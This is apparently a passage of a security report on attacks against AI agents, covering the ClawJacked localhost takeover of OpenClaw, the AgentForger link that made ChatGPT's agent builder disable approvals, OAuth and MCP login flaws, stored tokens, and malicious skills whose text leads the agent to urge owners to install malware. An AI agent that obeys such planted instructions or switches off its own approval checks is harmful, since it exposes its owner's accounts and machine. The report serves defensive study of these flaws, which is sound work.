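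Signature checks have limits. An attacker who records a genuine request can send it again with its valid signature, unless the adapter also checks a timestamp or rejects requests it has already processed. An attacker who steals the signing key can sign anything, and adapters do leak secrets. Another 12 advisories covered adapters that exposed credentials or passed injected text to the agent, and in one case the software wrote Telegram bot tokens to its debugging log. A valid signature also shows only that a message came through Slack, for example, not that its contents are safe for the model to read.

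The 35 channel advisories in the February count fall into these three groups, of 13, 10 and 12. By mid-April there were 119, and the later ones may not divide in the same proportions.

### Web pages that reach the local port

By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only on the machine's internal loopback address (localhost). Several of the gateway's decisions were based on the mistaken assumption that anything connecting there must belong to the owner.

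The owner's web browser also runs on that computer, and it runs code from every site the owner visits. Browsers limit what a page from one site can do with another, mainly by stopping it from reading the other site's responses. They do not apply the same limit to WebSockets, the two-way connections that OpenClaw's gateway uses. A page from any site can try to open a WebSocket to a port on the visitor's own machine, and the server on that port is responsible for rejecting unwanted connections.

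Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) showed in February how a web page could take over an agent this way. The company named the flaw ClawJacked, according to The Hacker News (2026). In the scenario, a developer runs OpenClaw on a laptop, with the gateway on localhost behind a password and no extra plug-ins. The attack has five steps:

1. The developer visits a page that the attacker controls.
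2. A script on the page opens a WebSocket connection to the gateway.
3. The script guesses passwords until one works. The gateway had a limit on guesses, but it exempted local connections and did not log their failures.
4. The script registers itself as a trusted device. The owner would normally have to approve this, but the gateway approved local devices automatically.
5. The script now has an administrator's powers. It can give the agent orders, read the settings and logs, and list every connected device.

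Oasis Security ran the chain from an unrelated website and got as far as exchanging messages with the agent, while nothing on the screen showed the user what was happening. An attacker could then have told the agent to search the developer's Slack history for passwords or to run commands on a connected device.

The third step depends heavily on the strength of the password. Oasis Security measured hundreds of guesses per second. At 500 per second, a script would get through a dictionary of 100,000 common passwords in 200 seconds. Trying every combination of eight random lower-case letters (26⁸, or about 209 billion) would take about 13 years. Oasis Security's statement that a human-chosen password "doesn't stand a chance" is fair for the passwords most people choose. A long random token would have stopped the guessing, but an attacker who obtained the token some other way could still have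 exploited the other two mistakes.

OpenClaw classified the flaw as high severity and fixed it within 24 hours in version 2026.2.25. Older versions are still vulnerable.

Other agents with a local server can have the same flaw. One defense is to check the Origin header, which a browser attaches to each WebSocket request to identify the site that the page came from. The page cannot change this header, so the server can block other sites by refusing every origin except its own dashboard's. This does not stop a malicious program on the same computer, which can set the header to any value.

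Limiting guesses from local connections makes weak passwords harder to attack, but it creates a small new problem because a hostile page could guess wrong on purpose to lock the owner out. Requiring approval for local devices would have blocked the fourth step even after a correct guess, though the owner would face an extra prompt whenever they set up a new app. Where the gateway still approves local devices automatically, the token or password is the main defense against intruders, so it should be long and random.

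*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that proprietary agents often take ideas from open-source projects or start as copies of them. Some of these flaws may therefore exist in products whose code outsiders cannot inspect.

### The web consoles of hosted agents

An agent that runs on a company's servers has no port on its owner's machine, but the owner still manages it through a logged-in browser. This allows an old attack called cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker's link or page makes the victim's browser send a request that the website accepts as the victim's own.

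In June 2026 Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, reported such a flaw in ChatGPT and called it AgentForger. It affected Workspace Agents, an OpenAI product for building agents that can use services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive. To create an agent, a user describes it in a conversation with a builder, chooses which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it.

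The builder could also take its first instruction from the web address. When someone opened a link containing an instruction, the builder submitted the text and began work, rather than leaving it in the message box for the user to read first. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link to the genuine ChatGPT site and send the link by email.

In Zenity Labs' test, the attack took a single click. The builder created an agent and attached accounts the victim had already connected, so no new permission screen appeared. It changed the approval setting for Outlook from always asking to never asking. It then published the agent with staggered schedules that ran it every five minutes, and started a preview, which ran the agent on the victim's real accounts with approvals already off.

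After that, the attacker needed no further action from the victim. The agent checked the victim's inbox for the attacker's emails, followed the instructions in them and emailed back the results. The attack worked only if the victim was logged in, had access to Workspace Agents and had connected at least one service, but many of the people OpenAI built the product for meet those conditions.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. OpenAI removed the part of the web address that carried the instruction and detected no abuse, according to *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

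Removing the instruction from the address deals with only one of the two causes Zenity Labs identified. The other is that the builder could turn off approvals because text told it to. Hostile text that reached a builder another way, such as in a document the user asked it to work from, could still get it to turn them off. A safer design would keep approval settings on a separate screen that the model cannot operate. That would make the builder less convenient, since much of its appeal is configuring everything by conversation. A user could also still approve a bad agent without reading the details.

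ClawJacked and AgentForger are similar flaws in very different products. In both, the server treated a request from the owner's browser as if the owner had meant to make it. Moving an agent from a laptop to a company's servers removes the local port but doesn't fix this problem.

### Gateways on the public internet

Some gateways are open to anyone on the internet, so attackers need no such trick to reach them. In the latest dated count, from July 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys found more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels, according to *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026). Censys scans every public IPv4 address, the older and more common type of internet address, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026).

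For its first count, in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys searched for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", the assistant's control panel titles under two of the project's earlier names. It found 21,639 on 31 January, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. The search would have missed any panel whose title had already changed to the new name. A search like this also wouldn't reliably find gateways behind a tunnel or another company's login page.

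Other counts differ widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives a February figure from SecurityScorecard, which rates organisations' security. A March figure from Censys appears on longform.social, a weaker, second-hand source. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, repeats a far higher estimate from the same month.

| Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers | Reported by |
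|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Control panels that Censys found by page title | Censys |
| February | 40,214 | Instances that SecurityScorecard found, on 28,663 IP addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Instances that Censys identified from the software's responses | longform.social |
| Late March | More than 500,000 | "Internet-facing" instances, from reported live checks | *ASTELD* |
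| July | More than 54,000 | Control panels that Censys found | Sabin |

The two March figures differ by a factor of about eight, too much for a few days' growth to explain. The larger one may count something else, and the Censys figures fit better with the other scans. Counting addresses instead of instances would lower SecurityScorecard's total by about 29%. The fall from March to July could reflect a real decline or a change in what Censys counted.

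An exposed gateway may still require a token, as most of those that Censys saw in January did. Their owners were relying on that token and on the absence of flaws that attackers could exploit without it. *ASTELD* repeats an estimate that attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000 of the instances in its March figure through known flaws. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, but this does not show that attackers got in through OpenClaw.

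Sources disagree about why so many gateways are public. Techzine reports SecurityScorecard's finding that OpenClaw listens on every network interface by default. According to Oasis Security, Censys and OpenClaw's own threat model, it listens only on localhost by default. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to mistakes in setting up Docker (software that runs programs in containers), cloud installations and deliberate choices by owners. An installation package with different settings might explain the disagreement. Owners should check which address their gateway uses and not assume that the default is safe.

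n8n, a workflow automation program that connects AI models to services such as Slack, Google Drive and databases, is more exposed than OpenClaw. In July Censys found 113,926 public servers running it. Like an agent's gateway, n8n stores the credentials for everything it connects, so an attacker who takes over one server may gain access to many other systems.

Censys could read the software version on 89% of those servers. Of these, 76% ran a release with at least one critical flaw (a score of 9.0 or more out of 10 on the standard severity scale) made public between December 2025 and May 2026. Excluding critical flaws that work only with particular settings barely changed the result (75.9%). These figures are based on version numbers rather than attempted break-ins, so they don't show how many of the servers an attacker could take over. The typical server was 103 releases behind, or about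 four months, and 67% had no proxy in front of them.

The number of AI-related servers that Censys tracks, across 44 products, rose from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. OpenClaw did not exist in October, so if its 54,000 panels are all in the July total, they account for about half of the increase.

The simplest remedy is to keep the gateway on localhost and reach it from elsewhere through an encrypted tunnel, as OpenClaw's documentation recommends. This hides it from scanners and most attackers. It doesn't stop attacks from a web page open in the owner's browser, and it can weaken security if the gateway trusts local connections, because tunnel traffic may also arrive from a local address. An owner who uses a tunnel should require a token on every connection, including those that look local.

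Installing updates promptly fixes known flaws, but many owners wait until an attack is under way. Hinton describes this pattern with Cleo, a file-transfer program that Censys also tracked. In a typical month before late October 2024, owners upgraded 1.9% of Cleo servers. The rate rose to 38.4% after news of a critical flaw, and 63% had been upgraded by January, after a second fix and reports of attacks. Hardly any servers running the oldest versions were upgraded.

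## OAuth callbacks, client registration and stored tokens

The imagined assistant writes to its owner's calendar with an access token, a string it attaches to every request. The calendar service usually accepts the token from anyone who presents it, so an attacker who obtains one can use it too. The attacker can steal the token from the owner's computer or interfere with the login so that the service issues a token to the attacker instead.

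### The login, step by step

Suppose the assistant reaches the calendar through an MCP server that the calendar company runs. The login also involves the owner's browser and an authorization server, which checks who the owner is and issues tokens. In OAuth's terms, the assistant is the client. The flow in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) goes roughly as follows:

1. The assistant contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses the request and tells the assistant where to find its authorization server.
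2. The assistant opens the owner's browser at the authorization server's login page. The link contains the assistant's client ID, a callback address (the `redirect_uri`), the permissions it wants (known as scopes), a random `state` value and a PKCE challenge.
3. The owner logs in, sees a consent page and approves the request.
4. The authorization server sends the browser to the callback address with a short-lived code and the same `state` value.
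5. The assistant sends the code directly to the authorization server's token endpoint, the address that issues tokens. It receives an access token and sometimes a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens later without the owner.
6. The assistant attaches the access token to its calendar requests.

The OAuth authorization code passes through the browser, so it may end up in the browser's history or a log, or another program may intercept it. The `redirect_uri` parameter, the `state` parameter and PKCE each guard against a different misuse of the code.

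The `redirect_uri` determines who receives the authorization code. The authorization server must check that this address exactly matches one that the client registered. Otherwise an attacker could take a genuine login link, replace the callback address with their own and receive the code when the account owner logs in.

The `state` value ties the callback to a login that the owner started. The assistant saves it before opening the browser and rejects any callback that lacks it. OpenClaw's login for Chutes, a service that runs AI models, let users paste in callback data by hand, which could bypass the `state` check, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Chutes manual OAuth state validation bypass can cause credential substitution* (2026). An attacker who persuaded a user to paste the wrong data could make OpenClaw store tokens for the wrong account. Version 2026.2.14 fixed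 this by requiring the full callback address and checking the `state` in it.

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) ensures that only the program that started a login can finish it. The client creates a long random string, the verifier, and keeps it secret. The login link contains only a hash of the verifier:

challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

SHA-256 is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and BASE64URL encodes the result in URL-safe characters. In step 5, the client sends the verifier with the code. The server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 2. A thief who has only the code cannot supply the verifier, so the check fails.

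OpenClaw defeated this protection in two places by using the verifier as the `state` value. Because the server returns `state` in the callback address, anyone who captured that address got both the code and the verifier. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes the mistake in the macOS app's beta set-up for Anthropic accounts. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.2.25. The Google Gemini login had the same flaw until version 2026.4.2, according to another entry in the database. Both values are random strings, so the login still worked and an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

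### Clients that register themselves

Before agents, a developer usually registered a program with each authorization server by hand. Google Cloud, for example, asks for a company name, a domain, contact details and links to a privacy policy, as hi120ki explains in *Weaponize the MCP*. Manual registration is impractical for a general-purpose agent, whose user may connect it to any of thousands of servers with no prior relationship to its developer.

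Dynamic client registration lets software register itself as an OAuth client without human approval. The program sends its name and callback addresses to the authorization server and immediately receives a client ID. If registration is open to everyone, an attacker can register a client with their own callback address. The exact-match check on the `redirect_uri` then offers little protection, because the address in the attacker's request matches the one they registered.

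Consent phishing is older than MCP, but open client registration makes it easier, because an attacker can do it anonymously and replace a blocked client within seconds. The attacker registers a client with a plausible name, sends the victim a login link, and receives a token if the victim approves the request. The link leads to the real service, so neither checking the domain nor using a passkey helps. As hi120ki points out, PKCE does not help either, because the attacker started the login and already has the verifier.

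Specialists disagreed somewhat about how much this matters. On the OAuth working group's mailing list, Parad (2025), in *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, worried that open registration would let attackers use a trusted login server to send people to malicious sites. Aaron Parecki replied that existing guidance already covers this, since a server must have the user log in first and should not automatically redirect anyone to an address it does not trust. Parad agreed that this greatly reduces the harm but doubted that many providers were thinking about it. Parecki's answer depends on the user having a chance to stop, which the next attack does not give them.

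### The confused deputy

Many companies already have an authorization server that does not allow open registration. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of 660 tested authorization server endpoints (4%) supported open registration. To serve agents anyway, companies often build their MCP server as a proxy. Agents register with the proxy, which acts as their authorization server. The proxy then logs in to the company's existing authorization server as a single client, using one fixed client ID for all the agents.

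The existing server cannot tell these agents apart, and many such servers remember a user's consent so that they don't have to ask again. Together these allow a confused-deputy attack, in which an attacker gets a program to misuse authority that it legitimately holds. If the assistant's calendar server is a proxy, the attack goes like this:

1. The owner connects the assistant in the normal way. The calendar's authorization server remembers that the owner approved the proxy.
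2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, using a callback address on the attacker's site.
3. The attacker sends the owner a link that starts a login for this client.
4. The owner clicks the link, and the proxy forwards the browser to the calendar's authorization server under the usual client ID.
5. That server recognises the ID, skips the consent page and sends a code to the proxy.
6. The proxy creates its own code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's callback address.
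7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the calendar with the owner's permissions.

Every callback address in this sequence matches its registration. The owner consented only to the assistant, but the server wrongly recorded this as consent for everything that uses the proxy.

The first part of the remedy is for the proxy to ask for consent separately for each client. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires the proxy's consent page to name the client, list the permissions and show the callback address before the proxy forwards anyone to the other service. The owner would then see an unfamiliar client asking for access.

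Obsidian Security found a way to bypass a proxy's consent page when it is the only safeguard. The attacker starts the login in their own browser, approves the proxy's page and copies the link that leads on to the other service. The owner who clicks that link skips the proxy's page and goes straight to the other service's login, which still has the owner's earlier consent on record.

The proxy therefore also has to check that the login finishes in the same browser where it was approved. After the approval, the proxy sets a cookie in that browser and links it to a fresh `state` value. When the callback arrives, the proxy compares the two. The owner's browser does not have the attacker's cookie, so the proxy refuses to issue a code. Setting the cookie before approval would let an attacker skip the consent page.

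An attacker who can plant a cookie in the owner's browser can defeat even this check. Obsidian Security showed this on the MCP server of Wix, a website builder, by simulating control of a Wix subdomain on a test machine, but did not show that a real attacker could have taken over that subdomain. Starting the cookie's name with `__Host-` prevents this attack, because browsers do not let a subdomain set such a cookie for another host.

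Square, a payments company, had a consent page on its MCP server but had not tied it to the browser session. A merchant who had connected before could lose control of their account with one click. Obsidian Security obtained a token this way in a test and used it to call Square's services. Square first responded by restricting which callback addresses new clients could register, but existing clients continued to work. A company that closes open registration also needs to review the clients it has already accepted.

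Another company, which Obsidian Security did not name, had no consent page. Its proxy put the agent's callback address inside the `state` value without protecting it from changes, so an attacker could edit the address and did not need to register a client. The resulting token also contained the victim's access key for the company's underlying service, which let the attacker bypass the MCP server. Obsidian Security reported its findings in July and August 2025, and the companies fixed the flaws in late September. The MCP specification added guidance on these attacks in November.

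### The study of 119 servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for such flaws more widely. They used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible servers and confirmed that 7,973 were live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% offered tools without authentication, 29% used fixed keys or tokens and 30.45% used OAuth.

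Most of the unauthenticated servers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses, to anyone who could connect.

Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, 1,118 advertised open registration. Zhou and colleagues excluded duplicates, broken servers, servers with strict company access controls and some others, which left 119 that they could test from start to finish. They connected to each one with a common programming agent and recorded the traffic. Their software grouped the messages into complete logins and checked them for missing protections. It then sent altered requests, for example with a different callback address or without PKCE. The researchers inspected the consent pages and checked each alert by hand, and found that 325 of the 379 alerts were real flaws and 54 were false alarms.

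| Category | Flaw | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | Lets an anonymous client register any callback address | 114 |
| Dynamic registration | Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Delegated authorization | Requires PKCE from the agent but omits it when logging in to the other service | 12 |
| Delegated authorization | Trusts a callback address in an unprotected `state` value | 7 |
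| Open client environment | Accepts a login without PKCE or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| Open client environment | Does not show the callback address to the user | 72 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Does not properly check the callback address against the registered one | 28 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Uses a missing or predictable `state` value | 3 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Accepts the same code more than once | 6 |

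"Delegated authorization" refers to servers that log in to another service on the user's behalf, as the calendar proxy does. In an "open client environment," the agent runs on a machine the server operator doesn't control, so it cannot reliably keep a built-in password secret. The nine counts add up to 335, ten more than the total Zhou and colleagues report, but the difference is too small to affect the overall pattern.

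All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and 115 (96.6%) had a registration flaw. The researchers chose only servers with open registration, so the 96.6% figure does not apply to all MCP servers, or even to all those with OAuth. Letting a stranger register any callback address is also close to what open registration is for. It does not give an attacker access by itself, since the victim still has to click a link and normally has to approve the request.

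The flaw becomes much more serious when combined with others, such as a consent page that does not show where the code will go. Zhou and colleagues found that 39 servers had flaws in at least three of the four categories. They demonstrated full attacks only in controlled conditions and did not take over any real user's account. They reported the flaws to the companies and received nine entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, seven of them for malicious registration. Several vendors confirmed the reports, but the study gives no count of how many fixed their servers.

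One of their examples probably overstates the protection PKCE offers. A server for editing documents and projects accepted an altered callback address and did not require PKCE, so an attacker could receive a code and exchange it. But the attacker wrote the login link, so even if the server had required PKCE, the attacker could have included a challenge based on their own verifier, as in consent phishing. Checking the callback address would have stopped the attack. PKCE protects a code that an attacker intercepts from a login started by the owner's agent.

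OAuth failure rates are also high outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers lacked a defence against at least one known threat. Agent systems use a standard that many companies were already implementing badly, and proxies and open registration add more places to make mistakes.

### A real login page with a false token endpoint

In the attacks so far, the MCP server is honest but flawed. A malicious server can attack the login by giving the agent false directions. (It can also mislead the model through the descriptions of its tools, which is a separate problem.)

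An agent gets the addresses for login, registration and token exchange from a small metadata file published by the authorization server. Belt showed in *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* that MCP's official Python toolkit accepted these addresses without checking that they belonged together. The attack begins when the agent's owner connects it to the attacker's MCP server, perhaps because it offers a useful tool. The MCP server names an authorization server that the attacker also controls. That server's metadata gives the login page of a real provider, such as Google, but the attacker's address for token exchange.

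The attacker would first need a client ID that the real provider recognises, which the false registration endpoint can pass to the assistant. The owner then sees the real login page and logs in. The provider returns a code to the assistant, which sends it to the attacker's token endpoint along with the PKCE verifier. The attacker now has both values that PKCE was supposed to keep apart and can exchange the code at the real provider.

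Belt's demonstration captured the code and verifier but used a stand-in for the real provider's login page, so it did not exchange them for a token. According to Belt, Anthropic confirmed the attack was viable but closed the report as a duplicate, and there was no patch when Belt published the findings in early 2026.

False metadata can also do harm before anyone logs in. An agent on a company's server might fetch an address inside the company's private network because the metadata lists it. If an agent opens the login address by passing it to a command shell, a malicious address could run commands on the owner's computer. Under the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, clients should block private network addresses, accept only ordinary web addresses for logins and never use a shell to open them.

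### What the July 2026 revision changed

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 addresses the metadata attack with two checks on the issuer, the web address that identifies an authorization server. First, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer in the metadata to match the address the client used to find the metadata file. The client records this issuer before opening the browser. Second, if the callback includes an issuer, the client must compare it with the recorded one before sending the authorization code anywhere.

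The first check would not stop Belt's attack, because the false metadata correctly names the attacker's server as its issuer. The second check can stop it, because the assistant has recorded the attacker's server and rejects the real provider's callback, which names the real provider instead.

However, the second check only works if the real provider includes its issuer in the callback, which the revision recommends but does not require. If the issuer is missing, the client rejects the callback only when the metadata states that one will be included. In Belt's attack, the attacker writes the metadata and can leave that statement out. The security guidance acknowledges that the check gives no protection when an honest server does not send its issuer.

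Lauber (2026) explains in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* that the proposal did not make the issuer parameter mandatory, because not every authorization server sends it. The specification's maintainers expect to require it in a future revision. Giving each authorization server a different callback address is an alternative defence, but it does not work with the registration method that MCP now recommends.

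Client ID metadata documents are a replacement for dynamic registration. An agent's developer publishes a small file on its website with the agent's name and callback addresses. The file's web address serves as the client ID. When the agent starts a login, the authorization server fetches the file, checks that the client ID inside matches the file's address and accepts only the callback addresses listed there. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) still permits dynamic registration as a fallback for servers that do not support metadata documents.

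An attacker can no longer register anonymously with a server that accepts only these documents, and the server can allow or block clients by domain. But an attacker can buy a domain and publish a document there, so consent phishing remains possible if the server accepts documents from any domain. A proxy that accepts an unknown client's document and skips its own consent page also remains vulnerable to the confused-deputy attack, just like a proxy with open registration.

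The new documents also do not prove which program is running on the owner's computer. Many agents receive their callbacks on localhost. A malicious program on the same computer can use a well-known agent's ID, listen on localhost and receive the authorization code if the owner approves the request on a consent page that shows the real agent's name. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorization servers to display the callback's host name and recommends an extra warning for localhost, but an owner who expects a local agent to log in may see nothing unusual. The document system also creates a new risk for authorization servers, because a stranger could have them fetch an address inside their own private network.

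The revision also requires clients to store registered credentials separately for each issuer, so an agent does not use one authorization server's credentials with another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes to authorization and notes that none is a fundamentally new idea. OAuth specialists have used these mechanisms for years, which is reassuring about the design but less reassuring about adoption.

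Dynamic registration will remain in use for some time. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires a feature to stay deprecated for at least twelve months before removal, so dynamic registration cannot be removed before July 2027. In an earlier test, Obsidian Security found that only 3 of 78 MCP authorization servers supported the replacement. The specification had required clients to use PKCE since March 2025, yet 81 of the 119 servers in the study by Zhou and colleagues still accepted logins without it or with its weak form. Authorization also remains optional in MCP.

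### Tokens at rest

Even when the login is secure, an agent must store its token to keep working after a restart, and OAuth does not provide a safe place for it. According to the security company Hudson Rock, OpenClaw's unencrypted files often held tokens for services such as the work-tracking program Jira.

Other agents store tokens differently depending on the operating system. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept tokens for MCP servers in an unencrypted file on Linux. On macOS, Claude Code uses the system's encrypted keychain when available. OpenAI's Codex lets users choose the system's keyring, a similar encrypted store. SecretSpec has an interest in the subject because it makes a tool for managing secrets, but its account of Claude Code matches Anthropic's documentation.

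The Linux file's permissions stop other ordinary users of the computer from reading it. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes weaker protection in many early MCP tools, which kept long-term keys in plain text, often in files that any user of the machine could read. But file permissions do not stop a malicious program running under the owner's account, and they may not stop the agent either. If the imagined assistant's shell has the owner's access, an instruction in an email could lead the assistant to read its own calendar token and send it to a stranger.

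Malware can steal an agent's tokens without specifically targeting the agent. In February 2026, The Hacker News reported that malware had copied a victim's OpenClaw configuration, including the gateway's token. The malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an information stealer that criminals have used since 2018. It had no special feature for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock found that it had searched broadly for sensitive file types and folder names.

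An encrypted keychain makes this kind of theft harder, though malware running as the owner may still be able to request the token. Keeping tokens in a separate service that adds them to approved requests is safer, because neither the model nor its shell can read them. An attacker who controls the agent could still misuse the calendar while the connection is active, but could not take the token and use it elsewhere.

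Many MCP servers do not use OAuth tokens. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, examined more than 5,200 open-source servers and found that 53% relied on long-lived keys or similar fixed secrets. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* found that 9,294 of 19,402 servers (48%) recommended putting secrets in a `.env` file, a plain text settings file that often holds several credentials. A stolen long-lived key may work until somebody notices and replaces it.

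The damage from a stolen token depends partly on its scopes, the permissions it carries. A calendar assistant, for example, needs to read and add events, but not to delete the calendar or share it with strangers. MCP's guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk permissions and requesting more when a task requires them. But if a server does not specify which permissions a request needs, the client should, under the specification, ask for every permission on the server's published list. A general-purpose agent has no easy way to know which ones it can omit, so the server's developer has to keep that list short.

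Permissions can also accumulate. Under the specification, an agent that needs an extra permission should request its earlier permissions again along with the new one, so that it keeps access it still needs. Over months, an assistant could collect far more access than any single task requires. An owner can limit this by occasionally disconnecting the calendar and reconnecting it with only the permissions the assistant currently needs.

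Short-lived access tokens limit how long a thief can use them, but a thief who has the refresh token can get new ones. MCP therefore requires the authorization server to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that cannot keep a secret. After a theft, the owner should revoke access in the calendar service's settings, because deleting the assistant or its files does not cancel copies of the token. If the assistant connects through a proxy, the owner may have to revoke both the assistant's access to the proxy and the proxy's access to the calendar.

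Revoking an agent's access is harder when a company's central login system grants that access on an employee's behalf. Doyensec's *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare* examined a draft MCP extension for this. The draft did not specify how to cancel its three kinds of token if an agent began to misbehave. It also let a company approve an agent's permissions by policy, without showing the employee a consent page. An employee might therefore not know that an agent could write to the company's code repository, and the security team would have no standard way to cut off its access quickly.

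## How an installed skill gains the agent's authority

The publisher of a malicious skill may be able to reach everything the agent can, because the agent follows the skill's instructions and already has the calendar token and access to the inbox and shell. By comparison, a thief who steals only the calendar token can reach one account.

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen products have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. OpenClaw's skills have the same basic structure.

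### From the author to the context window

Li and colleagues divide a skill's life into creation, distribution, deployment and execution. Suppose the imagined assistant's skill turns travel confirmations into calendar entries.

A skill's author writes a SKILL.md file with a short header that gives the skill's name and description, and a body that gives the instructions in ordinary language. The author can also add scripts and reference files. Nothing checks that the instructions stay within the description. Such a check would be hard to write because a one-sentence description is too vague to compare the instructions against.

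The author then publishes the skill on a marketplace. The owner decides which skills to install by name, rating and download count, all of which an attacker can imitate or inflate. The model later chooses among the installed skills by reading their descriptions, which the skills' authors wrote. Publishing a skill is easy. The marketplace that attackers used in the ClawHavoc campaign of February 2026 accepted uploads from any account more than a week old, and the campaign involved at least 1,184 skills.

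Installation copies the folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. The owner approves it once, usually on the strength of the description. If *A* is the set of actions the agent can take and *D* is the set the skill declares, the owner has *D* in mind but the skill can direct the agent to do anything in *A*. Security researchers call the mismatch the consent gap:

consent gap = *A* ∖ *D*

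The travel skill declares that it reads email and writes to the calendar, but the agent's authority also lets it run shell commands and send messages. The approval also lasts for all later sessions, even if the skill's text changes.

At execution, the agent loads the skill in stages. When it starts, it puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the part of the context window that holds standing instructions from the operator (whoever sets up the agent, here the owner). When the model judges a skill relevant to a request, it reads the body. It opens the other files and runs the scripts only if the body calls for them. Suwansathit and colleagues, who examined OpenClaw's code in early 2026, describe a simpler process in which the agent loads the whole SKILL.md file into the context window at the start of a session.

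The model receives the text of an installed skill with the same authority as the owner's instructions, and nothing marks it as the publisher's. The model may still refuse a harmful instruction, and models differ in how often they do. The skill's header warrants closer review than its body because the header reaches the model even if nobody ever uses the skill.

Scripts pose a different problem, because the model receives their output but not their code. In December 2025 Cato CTRL, the research team of a network security company, built a skill disguised as a GIF converter. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning harmless output to the model.

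*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh et al., 2026) distinguishes authority from privilege. Installing a skill gives its author the authority to direct the agent, but it gives the agent no new privileges. A malicious skill therefore makes the agent a confused deputy, like the OAuth proxy that misused its owner's consent. Because every skill is limited to the agent's privileges, an owner can also reduce the danger of all of them at once by giving the agent less access.

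Taking a skill off the marketplace does not remove existing copies. Zenity Labs reported a campaign that ran throughout July 2026, passed 1.7 million installations and collected cloud credentials and SSH keys, which give access to remote computers. The hosting platforms removed the listings within twelve hours of hearing about them, but copies remained on mirror sites and users' machines.

### Browser extensions and code packages

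*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with older kinds of add-on. The table shows four of its categories. npm is the main registry of JavaScript packages.

| Property | Browser extension | npm package | MCP server | Agent skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for its code | Sandboxed | Full | Full | Full |
| Vetting | Moderate | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
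| Autonomy | None | None | Varies | High |
| Exposed to attack | Web pages, network | Build process | Files, network, model | Files, network, model |

A skill's scripts have about the same access as an npm package, which can also read a developer's files and send them to a remote server. Unlike a malicious package, which has to contain or fetch harmful code, a malicious skill can consist entirely of English instructions that the agent turns into commands, so its author doesn't need to know how to program.

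A browser extension works under tighter limits than a skill. The browser confines the extension's code and enforces a list of permissions, so an extension without permission to access a site cannot read it. Skills have no equivalent restrictions that every agent enforces.

Whether a skill or MCP server gets "full" access depends more on how it is installed than on its format. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md file runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's online service but with the user's own access in Claude Code, unless the user turns on isolation. An MCP server may also run on someone else's computer, where it cannot read the user's files directly.

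ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of add-on that OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, were much safer than skills. They ran on the provider's servers, could perform only the operations in a published list, and went through review before release. Few developers or users adopted them, partly because they were hard to write and could not describe a procedure with many steps. Skills solved both problems by replacing the list of operations with free text, but this also makes their behaviour hard to limit.

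### The fake Yahoo Finance skill

Suwansathit and colleagues found that "yahoofinance", a ClawHub skill advertised as a way to look up financial data, had no financial functions. Its SKILL.md file consisted of a notice, headed "Prerequisites", that the skill would not work without a helper program whose name closely resembled OpenClaw's.

Windows users were to download an archive and run the program inside. Mac users were to visit a text-sharing site, copy an installation command and paste it into the terminal. Many legitimate programs have similar prerequisites, so these steps were not obviously suspicious to the model or the owner.

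The attacker kept the malware outside the skill's folder. The Windows archive held seven blocks of data with an entropy of at least 7.94 bits per byte, out of a maximum of 8. This suggests encryption, which leaves a scanner little to recognise. The program that would load the blocks came from a separate address. The Mac command displayed a respectable-looking web address while it decoded a second command, which fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it.

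The attack then worked through the agent:

1. OpenClaw loaded the notice into the context window as trusted text.
2. The model told the owner that the skill needed the helper program.
3. The owner, who trusted the agent, downloaded the program or pasted the command.
4. The attacker's code ran on the owner's computer.

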